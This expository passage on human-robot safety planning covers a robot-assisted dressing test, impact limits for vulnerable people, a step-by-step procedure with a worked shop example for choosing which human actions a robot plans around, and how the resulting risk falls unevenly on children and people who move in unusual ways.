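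Li and colleagues then had a robot pull a sleeveless jacket onto a real person's arm. When the gripper had to stay within 8 cm of the arm, the new planner finished in 29.3 seconds, while the one that had to avoid all contact took 223.5 seconds. Only one person took part, so the test shows that these times are possible but not that they are typical.

The proof also assumes that the arm moves smoothly and predictably, and that the person can't get hurt while the robot is stationary. Li and colleagues fixed the predicted region at a narrower width than the conservative one from the theory so that the robot could finish its tasks, which means part of its usefulness still came from a smaller bound.

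The impact limit has to suit the person. A bump that a healthy adult barely notices could injure someone with fragile skin or a recent fracture. This formula also doesn't cover an arm trapped between the robot and a chair. Robots in public places raise the same issue. In their simulation, Lo and colleagues didn't count contact as a collision if the robot was moving at 0.3 m/s or less, because people can easily avoid something that slow. A person who walks with a frame may not be able to.

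### A procedure for setting the size

A designer can combine these methods, starting with the ones that don't remove any actions:

1. List what people might do, and rank each action by the worst injury it could lead to under the robot's possible plans. Consider the most vulnerable person likely to be there.
2. Keep every action that could lead to a severe injury, however rare it is. Remove one only if it is physically impossible or something like a locked door prevents it.
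3. Look for the most useful plan that is safe against all the listed actions, including plans that watch, slow down or ask. If the delay is acceptable, keep the whole set.
4. If it isn't, state how many minor conflicts are acceptable. Remove actions that can cause only minor harm, starting with those that save the most time per added conflict, until the budget runs out.
5. Test the result on new encounters, and record both conflicts and delays.

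Suppose a light, slow robot works in a shop, and the operator accepts five minor conflicts per 1,000 encounters. Three actions can lead only to a harmless bump:

| Action | Minor conflicts per 1,000 if left out | Delay per 1,000 if kept |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches out to touch the robot | 2 | 300 s |
| Swings a bag into its path | 3 | 240 s |
| Pushes an empty trolley into its path | 10 | 500 s |

Leaving out the first two uses the whole budget and saves 540 seconds. Leaving out the trolley alone would save almost as much but cause twice as many conflicts as the operator accepts. "Steps back without looking" isn't in the table because an older customer who stepped back into the robot could fall and break a hip. It belongs with the severe actions, even if most people who did it would be unhurt.

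In practice the delays may not simply add up, because a plan that waits for one action may already be safe against another. The designer should therefore recompute the plan after removing each action. When there are too many actions to list, the designer can apply a probability threshold to the minor ones and set that threshold with conformal risk control. A limit of five in 1,000 requires at least 199 recorded encounters and holds only on average.

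The designer has to repeat the measurements after deployment, because customers may become bolder or learn to keep away. Changing the bound also changes how the robot moves and therefore how people react, so it is safer to shrink the bound in small steps, as with the safety radius of a car. If an action from the minor list causes a serious injury, the designer should move it to the severe list and check whether similar actions belong there too.

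If no useful plan is safe against all the severe actions, a smaller bound would leave some of them out of the planning, but people could still take them. The designer can instead make the robot lighter or slower, separate it from people, or decide not to use it in that setting.

### Who bears the cost

The total number of conflicts doesn't show who is in them. When the designer at the crossing leaves out "run", all 30 conflicts in 1,000 encounters involve people who run. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 people and half of the runners are children. A child then has a 30% chance of a conflict (15 in 50), compared with about 1.6% for an adult (15 in 950). The operator saves roughly half a second per trip compared with the watching plan.

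People who move in unusual ways bear the risk but get little of the saved time. Besides children, they may include people with an unsteady walk, people with dementia and anyone running from danger. *Safety with Agency* describes the operational design domain as a kind of social contract between the operator, the public and policymakers. That description fits only if the people whose behaviour the designer leaves out at least know this and can object.

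Too much caution also has drawbacks, and the operator isn't always the one who bears them. A person who needs help getting dressed has to sit with one arm in a sleeve for almost four minutes if the robot is never allowed to touch them. They might well prefer a robot that sometimes bumps their arm gently, and they are in a good position to judge because they would take the risk and get the benefit. At the crossing, a child takes the risk and the operator gets the benefit, so the operator's willingness to accept 30 conflicts is a poor reason to leave out "run".
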